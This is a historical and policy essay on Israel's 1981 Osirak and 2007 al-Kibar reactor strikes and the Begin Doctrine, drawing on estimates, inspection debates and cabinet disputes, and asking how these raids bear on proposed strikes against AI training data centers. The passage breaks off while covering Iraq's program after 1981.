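# Osirak, al-Kibar and the Begin Doctrine as precedents for strikes on AI data centers

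## Reactors, preventive strikes and the Begin Doctrine

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. On 6 September 2007, they destroyed al-Kibar, a reactor Syria was secretly building near Deir ez-Zor. Neither reactor had started operating. The policy behind the raids is the Begin Doctrine, named after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the first. It holds that Israel will use force if necessary to stop hostile states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some strategists now cite the raids when they discuss attacks on data centers used to train advanced AI. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what kind of target a reactor is.

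### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for its core, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

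Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state that wants it needs a reactor. Natural or lightly enriched uranium fuel is mostly uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can. The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb is one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. A 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time therefore makes about 10 kilograms a year (30 × 0.9 × 365 grams) and passes the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold in about ten months. Workers then have to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes this as easier than enriching uranium, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and ordinary chemistry can separate them. But the spent fuel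 is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote-controlled equipment.

The uranium route needs no reactor. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Fuel for a typical power reactor contains 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90 percent or more. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use the tiny difference in their mass to separate them. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward. The slightly enriched gas near the middle then passes through a long series of further centrifuges.

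Magnets can also separate uranium isotopes. In electromagnetic separation, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the isotopes land in separate collectors. The method is old, and exporters guarded it less closely than centrifuges. In a review of the technique, Gsponer and Hurni (1995) trace the discovery of Iraq's interest in it to the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva in 1979, two years before the raid on Osirak.

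The reactor is a much more convenient target for an attacker. It is one large structure that takes years to build, and nothing else on the plutonium route can replace it, because a reprocessing plant needs irradiated fuel. A running reactor is also hard to conceal, because its heat (30 megawatts in the example above) has to be released, usually into a river or the air.

Enrichment used to be just as conspicuous. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that the gas centrifuge had changed this. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he compared centrifuge plants with the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method called gaseous diffusion. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 drew nearly three times as much electricity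 as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million.

*Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives similar figures, about 500 square meters of floor and 200 kilowatts of power. The power is 1/150 of the heat from the 30-megawatt reactor. Satellite pictures with one-meter resolution are good enough to estimate the scale of a known plant, such as Pakistan's at Kahuta, but an analyst first has to know roughly where to look.

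Governments took some time to absorb this. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC, 2004) described how officials had for years assumed that nobody could hide an enrichment or reprocessing plant from inspectors and intelligence agencies. Meanwhile, centrifuge technology had spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. However, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that Iraq and South Africa had concealed the size and details of their programs, but not every sign that the programs existed.

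### What inspectors can and cannot see

Monitoring is the peaceful alternative to bombing a suspect reactor. The IAEA's safeguards use nuclear material accounting, seals, cameras and regular inspections to detect any diversion of that material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Iraq and Syria had both joined the treaty. Osirak came under safeguards, but Syria never declared al-Kibar.

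The Office of Technology Assessment found that safeguards, as intended, made it very difficult to take a bomb's worth of material from a declared site unnoticed. But it worried that some states of concern had never joined the treaty, and that a member could stockpile material under inspection, withdraw, and keep it. The treaty also gave the IAEA no authority to search a country for undeclared plants. By 1993 the Office thought secret production was a greater danger than diversion from inspected sites. The later Additional Protocol lets inspectors check for undeclared activity in the states that have signed it.

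### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preemptive strike forestalls an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Berenji (2025) explains in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* that a state strikes preventively while its rival is weaker to avoid facing the same rival with nuclear weapons later.

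By these definitions, both reactor raids were preventive. Neither Iraq nor Syria had a bomb, and Begin himself estimated that Iraq was two to four years from its first bombs. Governments accept self-defense against an attack that is under way or imminent far more readily than a war against a threat that may never develop. Preventive strikes also require different evidence, because the attacker has to forecast what another government will do with a facility that is not yet running, rather than detect an order or a mobilization.

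### What Israel announced in June 1981

The Israeli government announced the Osirak raid the day after it took place. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Yehuda Blum, sent the text to the Security Council in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (United Nations, 1981). The government claimed to know, from sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt", that the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target. It gave two possible dates for the reactor to start operating, the beginning of July or the beginning of September 1981. After that the reactor would be "hot", meaning fueled and running, and bombing it could release radioactive material. The government wrote that fallout over Baghdad would then have hurt tens of thousands of residents, that no Israeli government could contemplate such an attack, and that Israel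 would have had to watch Iraq make its bombs.

Near the end comes the sentence that later writers treat as the doctrine. "Under no circumstances," the government declared, "will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people." (Some newspapers printed a slightly different English version, which begins "On no account".)

Both dates in the statement are for starting a reactor. It includes no date for an Iraqi bomb, let alone an Iraqi attack. The urgency came from an opportunity to strike that was about to end.

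Begin met the press on Tuesday 9 June. According to TIME's *Attack*, he repeated his argument about the hot reactor but raised the casualty figure from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, and said that Iraq would soon have been able to make three to five Hiroshima-type bombs. He described "a terrible dilemma" between staying passive and losing the last chance to act without mass casualties. He invoked the Holocaust, saying "Never again, never again." He also turned the previous day's sentence into a pledge, quoted by Berenji: "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics* adds that he promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. Asked about Libya, he joked that Israel would deal with one lunatic at a time. On American television on 15 June he went further,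 saying "This attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel."

The statement from Begin's government quoted Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, as saying that the reactor was "being constructed against Israel alone", and Begin read reporters a similar line from a Baghdad newspaper. A letter in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation disputed this evidence early on. It said that the Iraqi text attributed to the Israelis the idea that the reactor endangered Israel, and that Saddam did not appear to have said anything of the kind.

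### An unofficial doctrine

*The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin, 2018) calls the doctrine "unofficial". The Israeli government did not write it down as a doctrine in 1981, and people named it later, based on what Begin had said. The practice may predate his statements, since Israeli agents had worked against Egypt's rocket program as early as 1962.

The doctrine has no agreed text, and its wording has changed over time. Begin's government spoke of "an enemy" and of weapons of mass destruction in general. Talbot quotes a narrower version in *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, which covers only a regional enemy "committed to the destruction of the Jewish state". Yadlin narrows it further, to nuclear weapons. His version is closer to how Israel has behaved, since Syria also had chemical weapons in 2007 and Israel's raid that year did not target them.

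Later leaders have kept the policy. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* reports that when Israel finally admitted the Syrian raid in March 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said its policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies remained consistent. But the doctrine has never made the decision to strike automatic. Yadlin writes that ministers and generals disagreed as much before the 2007 raid as they had in 1981, before the doctrine existed.

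### Yadlin's case against striking

Amos Yadlin flew in the 1981 raid as a pilot and headed Israeli military intelligence during the 2007 one. He thinks both were right. (He calls such strikes "preemptive", a common loose usage.) Yet his essay begins with six arguments against attacking a reactor, and he calls them critical.

One reason not to strike a reactor is that the raid may fail. Reactors are well defended, and a failed attack means lost lives and prestige. The year before the Osirak raid, the United States had failed disastrously to rescue its hostages in Tehran. Even a successful raid can bring condemnation and sanctions, because other governments regard it as aggression. The enemy may respond with missiles or all-out war, especially if the two countries share a border. Waiting may also remove the threat, since a hostile regime may fall or the great powers may end its program by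 other means, as happened with Libya's. If the regime is determined to get a bomb, destroying a reactor delays it by only a few years and may even speed up the effort.

Yadlin's remaining argument, about timing, carries over most directly to other technologies. An attacker can destroy a reactor only before it is hot. At an early stage, Yadlin writes, "attack feasibility is high while legitimacy is low". By the time an attack would be considered legitimate, it is no longer an option.

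The dilemma arises because, as a reactor project progresses, the evidence of a weapons program improves but less time remains before a strike would release radioactive material. A half-finished research reactor could be meant only for research. Its owner can point to inspectors and a treaty signature, and an outsider who bombs it looks like the aggressor. Fuel in the core would persuade many doubters, and a stock of separated plutonium would persuade more, but by then bombing the site would contaminate people living nearby.

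An air force could still bomb a reactor once it is running, but doing so would harm civilians and bring blame on the attacker. The deadline therefore holds only to the extent that the attacker is unwilling to cause that harm.

Yadlin answers his own list with hindsight. Both Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, later used chemical weapons on their own people, and the Islamic State went on to capture the ground where al-Kibar had stood. Both programs also stayed out of action for longer than any technical estimate would have predicted. But he grants that outside circumstances contributed heavily to this, and he names the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Syrian civil war as the reasons neither program will return for decades. Nobody planning a raid in 1981 or 2007 could have counted on either war. His argument shows that the raids turned out well, but not that what the planners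 knew at the time justified the risk.

He also doesn't expect the method to work forever. He writes that Israel's enemies studied the raids, and that centrifuges are easier to disperse, conceal and protect than reactors. Talbot makes the same point about Iran, which spread its program over many sites and put the most important ones underground. The chance to stop a program like that shrinks gradually as the tunnels get deeper and the sites multiply, so an attacker can always believe there is a little more time.

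### Why AI strategists look to these raids

A data center is one or more buildings full of computer chips, with the power supply and cooling to run them. Developers make an advanced AI model there in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation. The run produces the model weights, a file of numbers that makes up the trained model and can be copied by anyone who holds it. Some strategists expect such runs to lead to AGI, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They fear that the first state to get there could dominate the rest. To them, a large data center is much like a reactor because it is expensive, is visible from above, needs a lot of power, and is used to make something whose danger lies mostly in the future. This resemblance explains the interest in Osirak and al-Kibar. It also explains proposals such as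 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and so deter it.

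## The 1981 strike on Osirak: what Israel knew and why it acted in June

France sold Osirak to Iraq openly, Iraq declared the reactor to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors had visited the site before Israeli aircraft destroyed it. Israel's leaders therefore already knew about the reactor, but they had to judge what Iraq wanted it for and how much plutonium it could make.

### What France sold

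Iraq had owned a Soviet research reactor since 1968, and around the end of 1974 it opened talks with France about a bigger one. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that the Iraqis first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt Osiris-type research reactor and a much smaller one called Isis. Italy sold Iraq supporting laboratories, including hot cells, which are shielded chambers where technicians can handle radioactive material by remote control and potentially extract plutonium from it. Air Force Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) attributes France's motive mainly to oil, which Iraq offered at favorable prices soon after the Arab embargo of 1973 and 1974.

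Iraq's choice of equipment was evidence of its purpose. Ford, an American fighter pilot who interviewed Israeli policy makers, points out in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005) that Iraqi scientists had barely begun to use their Soviet reactor. Iraq also did not ask for one of the modern power reactors France was building, as a country short of electricity might have. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", while acknowledging that its declared purpose was different.

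He later denied it, telling The Times in July 1980 that Iraq had no program to make a bomb. *The Israeli Air Strike and Related Issues* (1981), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of hearings held that June, reprints the interview. Few outsiders believed him. Even Reiter, who thinks the raid failed, accepts that the reactor was part of an effort to acquire a nuclear weapon.

The newspaper line about "the Zionist enemy" that Begin read to reporters was much weaker evidence. He attributed it to al-Thawra of 4 October 1980, but American monitors of the foreign press did not find it in that day's issue, according to their note in the Senate record. The closest match was an editorial in another paper, al-Jumhuriyah, which presented the danger to Israel as Begin's own claim. By 14 June the Israeli newspaper Davar was reporting that the Foreign Ministry had told its diplomats to stop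 using the quotation. Ford still printed it in 2005, and Air Force Magazine printed a version in 2012.

### How much plutonium it could make

Osirak's fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent. It contained very little uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium, so the fuel itself would have yielded hardly any plutonium. To produce more, the Iraqis would have had to add natural uranium. According to Reiter, the most effective way was to put 15 to 20 uranium elements into the core and surround it with a blanket of more uranium.

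Reiter collected four estimates of how much plutonium this could produce in a year, and notes that the most sophisticated bomb designs need about 5 kilograms. Dividing 5 kilograms by each estimate gives the time the reactor would have to run to produce enough plutonium for a first bomb. The last column below assumes that the reactor started on 1 July 1981, roughly the earlier of the two dates in the Israeli statement, and ran without a break.

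| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Running time for 5 kg | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | mid-February 1982 |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | October 1982 |
| Iraq (late 1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years | January 1984 |
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years | July 1986 |

By the Israeli estimate, Iraq could have had the plutonium for a bomb before the spring of 1982, so waiting a year to see how diplomacy went would have been too long. The CIA's estimate would have given Israel until 1986, but the CIA produced it two years after the raid, so it could not have influenced anyone in 1981. Both dates are only for producing the plutonium. Herbert Kouts, who ran the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the senators to allow perhaps another year to put the material into a useful form, and an unknown time after that to build a weapon.

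The estimates are closer than they look because they describe different ways of running the reactor. According to Reiter, the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) gave 1 kilogram a year as its main figure but added that a uranium blanket around the core could raise this to 10. That upper figure was higher than Israel's, but the CIA doubted that Iraq could build such a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing.

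The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also distinguished between normal research and running the reactor only for plutonium. Its specialist Warren Donnelly guessed that normal research would yield at most 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, and that running the reactor only for plutonium would probably yield 6 to 10, with 20 as an unlikely maximum. The State Department's "high case" was 5 to 10 kilograms. It assumed that Iraq could make or buy up to 200 natural uranium elements a year, run the reactor at full power for 300 days, hide the elements from inspectors, and reprocess all of them soon afterward. The department considered these assumptions not credible. The French and Iraqi figures fall between the estimates for the two modes, and Reiter does not explain what operating plan either figure was based on.

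A rough calculation supports the range for all-out production. A reactor splits about one gram of uranium-235 to produce one megawatt of heat for a day. Donnelly estimated that each kilogram split could yield half a kilogram of plutonium in the surrounding natural uranium, if that uranium absorbed every spare neutron. Osirak's design power was 70 megawatts, although Reiter cites a physicist's finding that its equipment limited it to 40. Over 300 days at 40 megawatts, the reactor would split 12 kilograms of uranium-235 and make 6 kilograms of plutonium. At 70 megawatts, it would split 21 kilograms and make 10.5, which puts Israel's figure of 8 kilograms near the middle of the range.

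Donnelly also gave the most reassuring estimate in the debate, that Iraq would need 10 to 30 years to make a single bomb. He assumed the reactor would produce 1 kilogram of plutonium a year in research mode. He put the plutonium needed for a bomb at 5 kilograms for a sophisticated design and 15 for a simpler one, then roughly doubled both figures because laboratories and workshops need more plutonium than ends up in the device. But the same report contains a scenario in which Iraq has a bomb within two years. That would have required all-out production, a finished and successful design, a way to extract the plutonium quickly, and nobody noticing, a combination Donnelly thought unlikely.

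Israel's estimate of what the reactor could do if Iraq cheated on a large scale and got away with it was therefore reasonable. But to treat mid-February 1982 as a deadline, Israel also had to believe that the cheating would go undetected or that nobody would stop it.

### Would anyone have noticed?

Reiter argues that someone would have noticed if Iraq had used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. French technicians were to work there continuously and send home daily reports, under an agreement that ran until 1989. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, and he expects that they would have installed cameras. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. Each rod was about a meter long, weighed up to 20 kilograms, and came out highly radioactive.

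Kouts told the senators that the scheme would leave other signs. The added uranium might give off a tenth as much heat as the core, so it would need its own cooling system, and the irradiated rods would have to be moved in heavy shielded containers. Reprocessing them would release traces that outsiders could detect. He granted that the IAEA's formal method, which checks declared material against accounting records, would probably not reveal the scheme, but he thought inspectors would catch it from what they saw on site.

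Roger Richter, an American inspector in the IAEA section that covered Iraq, thought inspectors at Osirak would see very little. He telephoned Senator Alan Cranston from Vienna a few days after the raid, resigned on 16 June, and testified to senators on the 19th. He told them that the inspectors would probably have to be Soviet or Hungarian, since only those nationalities had inspected Iraq since 1976 and a government could refuse any inspector it disliked. He said they would give several weeks' notice, then count the declared fuel and check that it was real. According to Richter, they could not enter the Italian laboratories unless Iraq declared that it had nuclear material there, and they could not ask about 100 tons of uranium concentrate that Iraq had bought from Portugal, because safeguards did not cover uranium in that form.

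Richter said inspectors would come only about every four months, and that Iraq could clear the reactor of illicit uranium within days. He said an inspector who then filed a clean report would have been "party to a very misleading process". He estimated that the reactor could produce 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year, well above the Israeli figure.

The Senate record also has an unsigned reply, apparently from a US government agency, that corrects Richter on several points. Iraq's safeguards agreement allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each French reactor, including some unannounced visits, and the IAEA could ask for special inspections on top of that. The thin inspections Richter described dated from before the reactor ran, when there was no plutonium to divert. The IAEA was still negotiating the detailed rules for Osirak and was considering measures such as cameras.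 Critics also objected, Reiter notes, that Richter had never been assigned to Iraq. But the reply agreed with him that the existing checks would not have been enough for a running reactor, so its reassurance to the senators depended on an inspection plan that did not yet exist.

The case for safeguards is stronger on fuel supply than on inspections. Iraq could not make its own fuel, and by Donnelly's account a reactor of this type needs a third of its fuel replaced every three weeks, so a full core would last about nine weeks. Even at the Israeli rate of 8 kilograms a year, nine weeks yields only about 1.4 kilograms of plutonium. To reach 5 kilograms, Iraq would have needed three or four full cores from France, with French technicians present at the reactor pool and fuel orders exceeding any plausible research need. If France had stopped deliveries at any point, production would have stopped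 within weeks.

Iraqi scientists disagreed about whether they could have evaded the inspectors. Imad Khadduri, who worked in the program, called the idea of secret production "delusional", according to Reiter. Khidhir Hamza, who also worked in the program, co-wrote an article in 1998 saying that the Iraqis expected to outwit the inspectors, but conceded in 2003 that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor." Several colleagues and inspectors have questioned Hamza's reliability.

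The case for waiting rested mainly on trust in France, whose record was mixed. France had refused to sell Iraq a gas-graphite reactor, and it had developed a low-enriched fuel called Caramel, which could not be used in a bomb, and offered it to Iraq in place of weapons-grade fuel. When Iraq refused, France kept to the original contract, partly because Caramel was not yet commercially available, and in 1980 it shipped about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

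The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, describes a further French precaution in an essay reposted as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). French officials told the United States, and it is unclear whether they told Israel, about secret technical measures to make the fuel harder to misuse. These included irradiating the fuel before delivery so that nobody could handle it safely without special equipment. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) concluded from the same documents that the Europeans had already contained Iraq's ambitions. The evidence about irradiated fuel does not support so strong a conclusion. Irradiation would have made the fuel harder to steal for a uranium bomb, but it would not have prevented Iraq from making plutonium by putting natural uranium next to the core.

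### What Israel tried first

Israel complained to France for six years. Ford lists more than a dozen approaches, beginning in April 1975, when the foreign minister, Yigal Allon, raised the deal with the French president and prime minister before its terms were final. The French, who had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, replied that they would act as though they had. In 1977 and 1978 the Israeli ambassador pressed France to insist on Caramel. In July 1980 the French ambassador to Israel argued that an Iraqi bomb would be lunacy, because Jews and Arabs lived so close together that it would kill many thousands of Arabs.

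Israel also appealed to Italy, West Germany and Iran, then under the Shah. An Iranian official declined to help raise the alarm because, according to Ford, that would have drawn attention to Iran's similar plans. The United States raised the matter with France and Italy, and in April 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Begin that the effort had failed.

On 6 April 1979, explosions at a French storage site wrecked the reactor cores shortly before they were due to leave for Iraq. Ford places the site at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the Mediterranean coast. Reiter places it near Toulouse, which is probably a slip for Toulon, the city next to La Seyne. A group calling itself the French Ecological Group claimed responsibility. The French police never caught anyone, but European authorities attributed the attack to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Air Force Magazine estimates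 that the attack delayed Iraq by six months.

On 13 June 1980 someone murdered Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist working for Iraq, in his Paris hotel room. The only witness, a French prostitute, was murdered less than a month later. In August three bombs went off at SNIA Techint, the Italian company supplying the hot cells, and scientists and technicians on the project received threatening letters. Reiter adds that two Iraqi engineers were killed. The Archive's essay attributes the sabotage and al-Meshad's assassination to Israel, but Ford warns that some of the incidents he lists may have had nothing to do with Israel.

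Iran bombed Osirak before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, days into the war Iraq had started, two Iranian Phantom jets broke off from a raid on a nearby power plant to attack the site. They caused only light damage, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Richter's supporters took this as proof of how easily Iraq could shut inspectors out. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and could still see the fuel, and that the IAEA accounted for all of it once inspectors returned.

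### The argument inside Israel

Begin had considered an attack since 1977, but at that time the air force would have had to use older Phantoms that could barely reach the target. The Shah's government in Iran had ordered American F-16s, and after the Iranian revolution they went to Israel instead. The first arrived in July 1980, well before Israel's own order was due. With extra fuel tanks, the F-16s could fly the more than 600 miles to Baghdad and back without refueling.

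By then Begin was also defense minister. Ezer Weizman, who had opposed a strike, had resigned from the post, and Ford thinks this reduced the dissent the cabinet heard. Agriculture Minister Ariel Sharon, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir, military chief of staff Rafael Eitan and air force commander David Ivry all supported a strike.

The cabinet made its decision in October 1980. By October 14, Begin favored military action but wanted more talks with the French and Americans. Soon afterward, Ford writes, Israel's ambassador in Washington told Begin that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the ministers to approve in principle the destruction of the reactor.

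The figure was almost certainly wrong. Reiter puts the French shipment at about 12 kilograms, roughly half the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity", and the unsigned reply to Richter also states that Iraq held less than that amount. The figure Begin had when he asked the cabinet to decide was above that threshold, but he was already inclined to strike, so the error may not have changed his mind.

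The two men in charge of Israel's intelligence on Iraq, military intelligence chief Yehoshua Sagi and Mossad chief Yitzhak Hofi, opposed the strike. After the war with Iran disrupted work at the reactor, both pressed Begin to call off the raid because the danger no longer seemed immediate. Air Force Magazine reports that Sagi's own service had estimated in the fall of 1980 that the reactor would start between July and November 1981. Sagi could accept that estimate and still oppose the raid, because starting the reactor would not immediately give Iraq a bomb. He lost the argument, and the Senate record lists him among the officials who appeared with Begin at the press conference on 9 June.

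Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party, objected too. The air force had planned the raid for Sunday 17 May. Peres wrote to Begin, urging him to wait for political change in France, where his friend François Mitterrand had promised to remove the reactor's military potential. Air Force Magazine reports that Peres asked Begin to wait until after the French election. Mitterrand won that election on 10 May, so the delay could only have helped by giving him time to take office and act. Begin postponed the strike, but Mitterrand then concluded that he had to honor the existing contract. Begin was furious and set a new date of 7 June.

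It is hard to know whether more patience would have worked. In December 1981, six months after the raid, France decided to supply only low-enriched fuel to any rebuilt reactor. Reiter suggests Mitterrand might have done this without the raid. But by then France was negotiating over a destroyed reactor, which must have made it easier to be strict.

### Why June

Israel's official argument about the hot reactor depends on two claims, one about the start-up date and one about the fallout.

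The start-up date was uncertain. The Times reported in July 1980 that Iraq expected to commission the reactor in five months, so by June 1981 it was half a year late. The Archive's essay still describes the date as disputed, and a former Iraqi scientist wrote much later that the reactor's aluminum pipes had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to repair. But an attacker who believes he must strike before start-up cannot count on more delays, and if the reactor could have started in July, early June was close to the last safe time to strike.

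The fallout claim was weaker. Donnelly examined it in a second CRS paper in June 1981, making almost every assumption as bad for Baghdad as he could. He assumed that a bomb hit the core directly and vaporized it just before a scheduled fuel change, when it would hold the most radioactive waste, about 2.4 kilograms. He also assumed that half of the waste rose into a cloud, that the wind carried the cloud toward the city, and that half of the waste in the cloud fell there. That would put 600 grams on 78 million square meters, or about 8 millionths of a gram per square meter. Treating the waste as though it were radium, he calculated that a resident would need many millions of hours of exposure to receive a dose that kills half of those exposed.

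The radium comparison understates the danger. Donnelly himself called it a substantial simplification, and waste fresh from a reactor is thousands of times more radioactive than radium, gram for gram. He argued more convincingly that the worst case could hardly happen, because the core consisted of 744 metal plates and ordinary explosives were unlikely to produce enough heat to vaporize them or lift the vapor high enough to travel. A successful attack would more probably have scattered pieces of fuel around the reactor building and up to several hundred feet outside it. That would have endangered people at the site, but Donnelly thought lethal exposure in Baghdad "most unlikely". Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, also rejected the claim that an attack on the running reactor would have spread fallout over the city.

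If Donnelly and Wilson were right, Israel could have waited until the reactor was running, watched what Iraq did with it, and bombed it later with far fewer deaths than Begin described. A later strike would still have contaminated the site, perhaps killed some of the French and Italian staff, and made other governments angrier. Those consequences may have been reason enough to strike early, but they are much smaller than the tens or hundreds of thousands of casualties that Begin's government spoke of.

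Israel was also due to vote on 30 June. Begin trailed Peres in the polls in May, and inflation had passed 120 percent in 1980. Ford concludes that domestic politics was Begin's main reason for ordering the strike when he did. In Air Force Magazine's more sympathetic account, Begin expected to lose and believed Peres would never act, so he had to destroy the reactor while he was still in office.

The timing alone cannot show whether Begin wanted votes or distrusted his successor, because either motive would have led him to strike before election day. The cabinet's decision in October 1980, eight months before the vote, counts against the electoral motive. So does Begin's agreement to postpone the strike in May at his opponent's request. But the election also gave him a personal deadline unrelated to Iraq, one day before the earliest date he expected the reactor to start.

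### The raid and what Washington knew

Eight F-16s, escorted by F-15s, took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai on the afternoon of 7 June. Each F-16 carried two 2,000-pound unguided bombs. The planners had chosen a Sunday because they believed the foreign technicians would have the day off. The technicians' day off was actually Friday, but most had gone home because the attack came late in the day. The bombing lasted about 80 seconds, and 14 of the 16 bombs hit the reactor. Ten Iraqi soldiers and one French engineer died, according to the Archive's essay.

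The United States had supplied the aircraft and, less knowingly, some of the intelligence. Air Force Magazine reports that CIA director William Casey had given Israel almost unlimited access to American satellite pictures of the site. But Walter Stoessel, the acting secretary of state, told the Senate committee that Israel had not consulted Washington about any phase of the operation or informed it in advance. *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (2023), an archive page, summarizes an American government message recording that Israel gave notice only after the attack, before the news was public.

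Israel had made its general intention fairly plain, but it withheld the decision and the date. In June 1980 Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, wrote that there was "no more dangerous issue than this one." In July he sent President Jimmy Carter and his secretary of state a telegram warning that Israel might attack with conventional weapons "regardless of the awesome consequences". Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and Lewis later said that the warnings had not reached the new administration, which he called a gap in "institutional memory". The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) finds that Reagan's officials softened toward Israel once they realized they should have seen the raid coming.

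Begin could have tried to stay silent about the raid. Iran was an obvious alternative suspect, since it was at war with Iraq and had bombed the same building eight months earlier. Silence might not have lasted long, because King Hussein of Jordan had seen the F-16s fly over his yacht in the Gulf of Aqaba and had tried to warn Iraq. Begin's government instead claimed the raid the next day, which gave him credit with voters and made the attack a warning to other states. The announcement also left other governments little choice but to respond in public.

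On 12 June, Reagan approved a strategy from Haig under which the United States would condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". The result was *Resolution 487* (1981), which the UN Security Council adopted on 19 June by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favor. The resolution "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and notes that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the online reference work Palquest, it also called on Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats in future and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Archive's essay adds that it asked Israel to place its own nuclear program under IAEA safeguards. The resolution imposed no sanctions.

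The United States held back four F-16s while it considered whether Israel had broken the terms of its American arms purchases, which allowed it to use the weapons only in legitimate self-defense. Stoessel told the senators that the administration regarded the issue as political rather than legal, and deliveries resumed on 1 September, after Begin had won his election. The IAEA's general conference suspended technical assistance to Israel that same month.

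## Iraq's weapons program after the strike, 1981 to 1991

Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but by January 1991, when the US-led bombing of the Gulf War began, it had a much larger nuclear weapons program than the one Israel had attacked. The new program relied on enriched uranium instead of plutonium, and foreign governments knew about only a small part of it. Writers still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

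### Jafar's release and the order to start again

Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in prison when Israel bombed Osirak. He had studied in Britain and worked for four years at CERN in Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Saddam Hussein jailed Jafar's colleague Hussain al-Shahristani in 1979 over alleged ties to an outlawed party, then jailed Jafar in 1980 for complaining about it. Reiter dates Jafar's imprisonment to 1979. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that he was jailed for 20 months. Since he returned to work in September 1981, this suggests he was jailed around the beginning of 1980.

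Reiter uses memoirs by Jafar and other Iraqi scientists to reconstruct what Saddam then told Jafar. Saddam complained that Israel could have nuclear weapons while Iraq could not. He said Iraq would need something to deter Israel with, and ordered Jafar to recover from the bombing and build a weapon in secret, saying that this was their goal "from today."

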